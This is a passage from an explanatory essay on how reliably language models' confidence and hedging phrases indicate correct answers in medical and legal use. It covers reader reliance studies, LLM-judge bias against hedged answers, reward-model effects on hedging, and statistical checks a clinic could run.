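Rathi and colleagues also tested readers, recruiting 45 people for each of French, German and Japanese who were fluent in that language and English. Participants saw geography questions with only the beginning of an answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on answers with strong confidence markers 55% of the time in French, 62% in German, 66% in English and 79% in Japanese. Japanese readers were also more willing than English readers to rely on hedged answers, perhaps because hedging is more common in Japanese.

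Multiplying reliance by the error rate gives the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and the reader relies on it. For GPT-4o this was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are rough because the reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from MMLU. People might be more careful with a question about their health than with trivia.

### Evidence from medicine and law

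Within the medical dataset MedMCQA and the legal dataset CaseHOLD, the marker tables of Liu and colleagues had average errors of only 6 and 10 points, respectively. This is encouraging, but a table can have a low error even if answers are about equally accurate whichever phrase accompanies them, and such a table does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested confidence estimates on medical questions from MedMCQA, and for nearly all of the estimates, accuracy barely rose as confidence increased. The estimates included stated percentages but not worded markers. They used different models from Liu and colleagues, so the two results are not directly comparable. Together, the results are some evidence that a clinic might learn how often a model is right without learning which of its answers are wrong.

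A table showing how accurate answers are for each confidence marker could be correct for MedMCQA as a whole but overstate accuracy for rare diseases and understate it for common ones. Anyone using a marker in one specialty therefore needs figures for that specialty.

Exam questions also differ from what people ask in practice. MedMCQA and CaseHOLD provide the answer options, and the questions contain the facts needed to choose between them. Patients leave out symptoms, and lawyers rarely provide a list of possible answers. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a 2025 study by Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. That study was not about the accuracy of hedged answers, but it is a reason to test markers on messages from worried patients as well as on exam questions.

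In medicine and law, a hedge can also describe the world instead of the model's confidence. "The lump is probably benign" may be a correct statement about lumps of that kind, even if this one turns out to be malignant. "The court will likely dismiss the claim" is a forecast. Marker accuracy, as the 2025 study defines it, applies to questions that already have a correct answer. Checking forecasts would require counting how often outcomes described as "likely" happen, and a court case may take years to resolve.

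### Can another model do the checking?

Reviewing hundreds of answers is expensive, so a clinic might ask a second language model to do it. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the wording of an answer affects such judges' verdicts. Its benchmark, EMBER, includes 2,000 answers to factual questions. Each has a plain version, one with a confident marker and one with a hedge. The judge receives a reference answer and decides whether the given answer is correct.

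The table shows how often each judge accepted right answers from GPT-4.

| Judge | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |

GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the right answers when they were hedged, and Llama-3-8B rejected more than half. GPT-4o was the second most affected of the five models, although Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges are less sensitive to markers. Human judges did much better. On samples of 100 answers, some of them wrong, their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and confident wording and 87.0% for hedged wording. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

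Rejecting correct hedged answers wastes a reviewer's time but is fairly safe. Accepting wrong confident answers is riskier. GPT-4o accepted about 17% of these, compared with 11% of hedged wrong answers. At that rate, about 13 of the clinic's 80 accepted errors would pass a second check. The real number would probably be higher, because the judges in this test had the correct answers and the clinic's judge would not. If tone affects the decisions of a judge without an answer key, that judge will be most likely to accept the confident errors that the clinic's rule has already let through.

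Automated judgments can also change how often models hedge. Developers train chatbots with reward models, which score possible answers so that training can favour the high-scoring ones. Zhou and colleagues tested one such model and found an average score of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for confident markers and −1.86 for hedges. Training with these scores would discourage hedging even when the answer was doubtful. If a clinic passes hedged answers to a person, that person could then receive fewer of them from a new version of the model, even if it was no more accurate.

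### The case for a local marker table

The low errors within MedMCQA and CaseHOLD support the reasonable objection that a hospital only needs to know what a marker means for its own questions, so the danger comes from using a table built from someone else's.

This is right, but a local table only measures the problem. The clinic's table would show that "almost certain" answers are right 79% of the time, and the clinic would stop accepting them unchecked. For answers with a given phrase to be 95% accurate when the model is right 60% of the time overall, the phrase would have to be almost 13 times as common in right answers as in wrong ones. "Almost certain" is only 2.5 times as common, and most real markers have lower ratios. On hard questions, a good local table may show that none of the model's phrases justifies skipping the review.

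Showing that a phrase is safe also takes a lot of grading. To be 95% sure that fewer than 5% of "almost certain" answers are wrong, the clinic would have to grade 59 of them and find no errors. A phrase with a true error rate of 1% would fail that test almost half the time. To be equally sure that fewer than 1% are wrong, the clinic would have to grade 299 answers and find no errors. If the test allowed a few errors, the clinic would have to grade even more answers.

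### Which uses does the evidence support?

Markers are much safer for choosing which answers to check first than for deciding which to accept unchecked. Suppose the clinician has time to review only 300 of the 1,000 answers. She will find about 120 errors if she picks them at random, and about 155 if she picks from the answers without "almost certain". If the model's habits change so that the phrase no longer carries information, she will find about 120 again. She would do worse than random only if the phrase became more common in wrong answers than in right ones. The acceptance rule has no such protection, because every additional error among the accepted answers reaches a patient.

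Sending hedged answers to a person for review is sensible, especially if the decision depends on whether the model hedged and not on which hedge it chose. For most models in Liu and Cohan's study, the difference between hedging and not hedging carried over to other datasets better than the ranking of the hedges did. But on the science questions of SciQ, for example, GPT-5's average internal confidence was lower in sentences without a hedge (0.74) than in those with "most likely" (0.81), so unhedged answers need some review too.

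A small random sample of the accepted answers would have exposed the clinic's problem. Suppose the clinic grades 30 of them and suspends the rule if at least four are wrong. If the true error rate is 21%, the check catches the problem about 90% of the time. If the rate is still 4.3%, the check raises a false alarm about 4% of the time. The clinic would have to repeat it when the model, the language or the type of question changes.

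The evidence doesn't support giving patients or clients a fixed translation, such as "likely means 80%", if that number was measured on other questions. It also doesn't support using small differences in wording to choose between two treatments or legal arguments. If the model's output uses "likely" for one treatment and "probably" for the other, that difference is almost no guide to which answer is more likely to be right.
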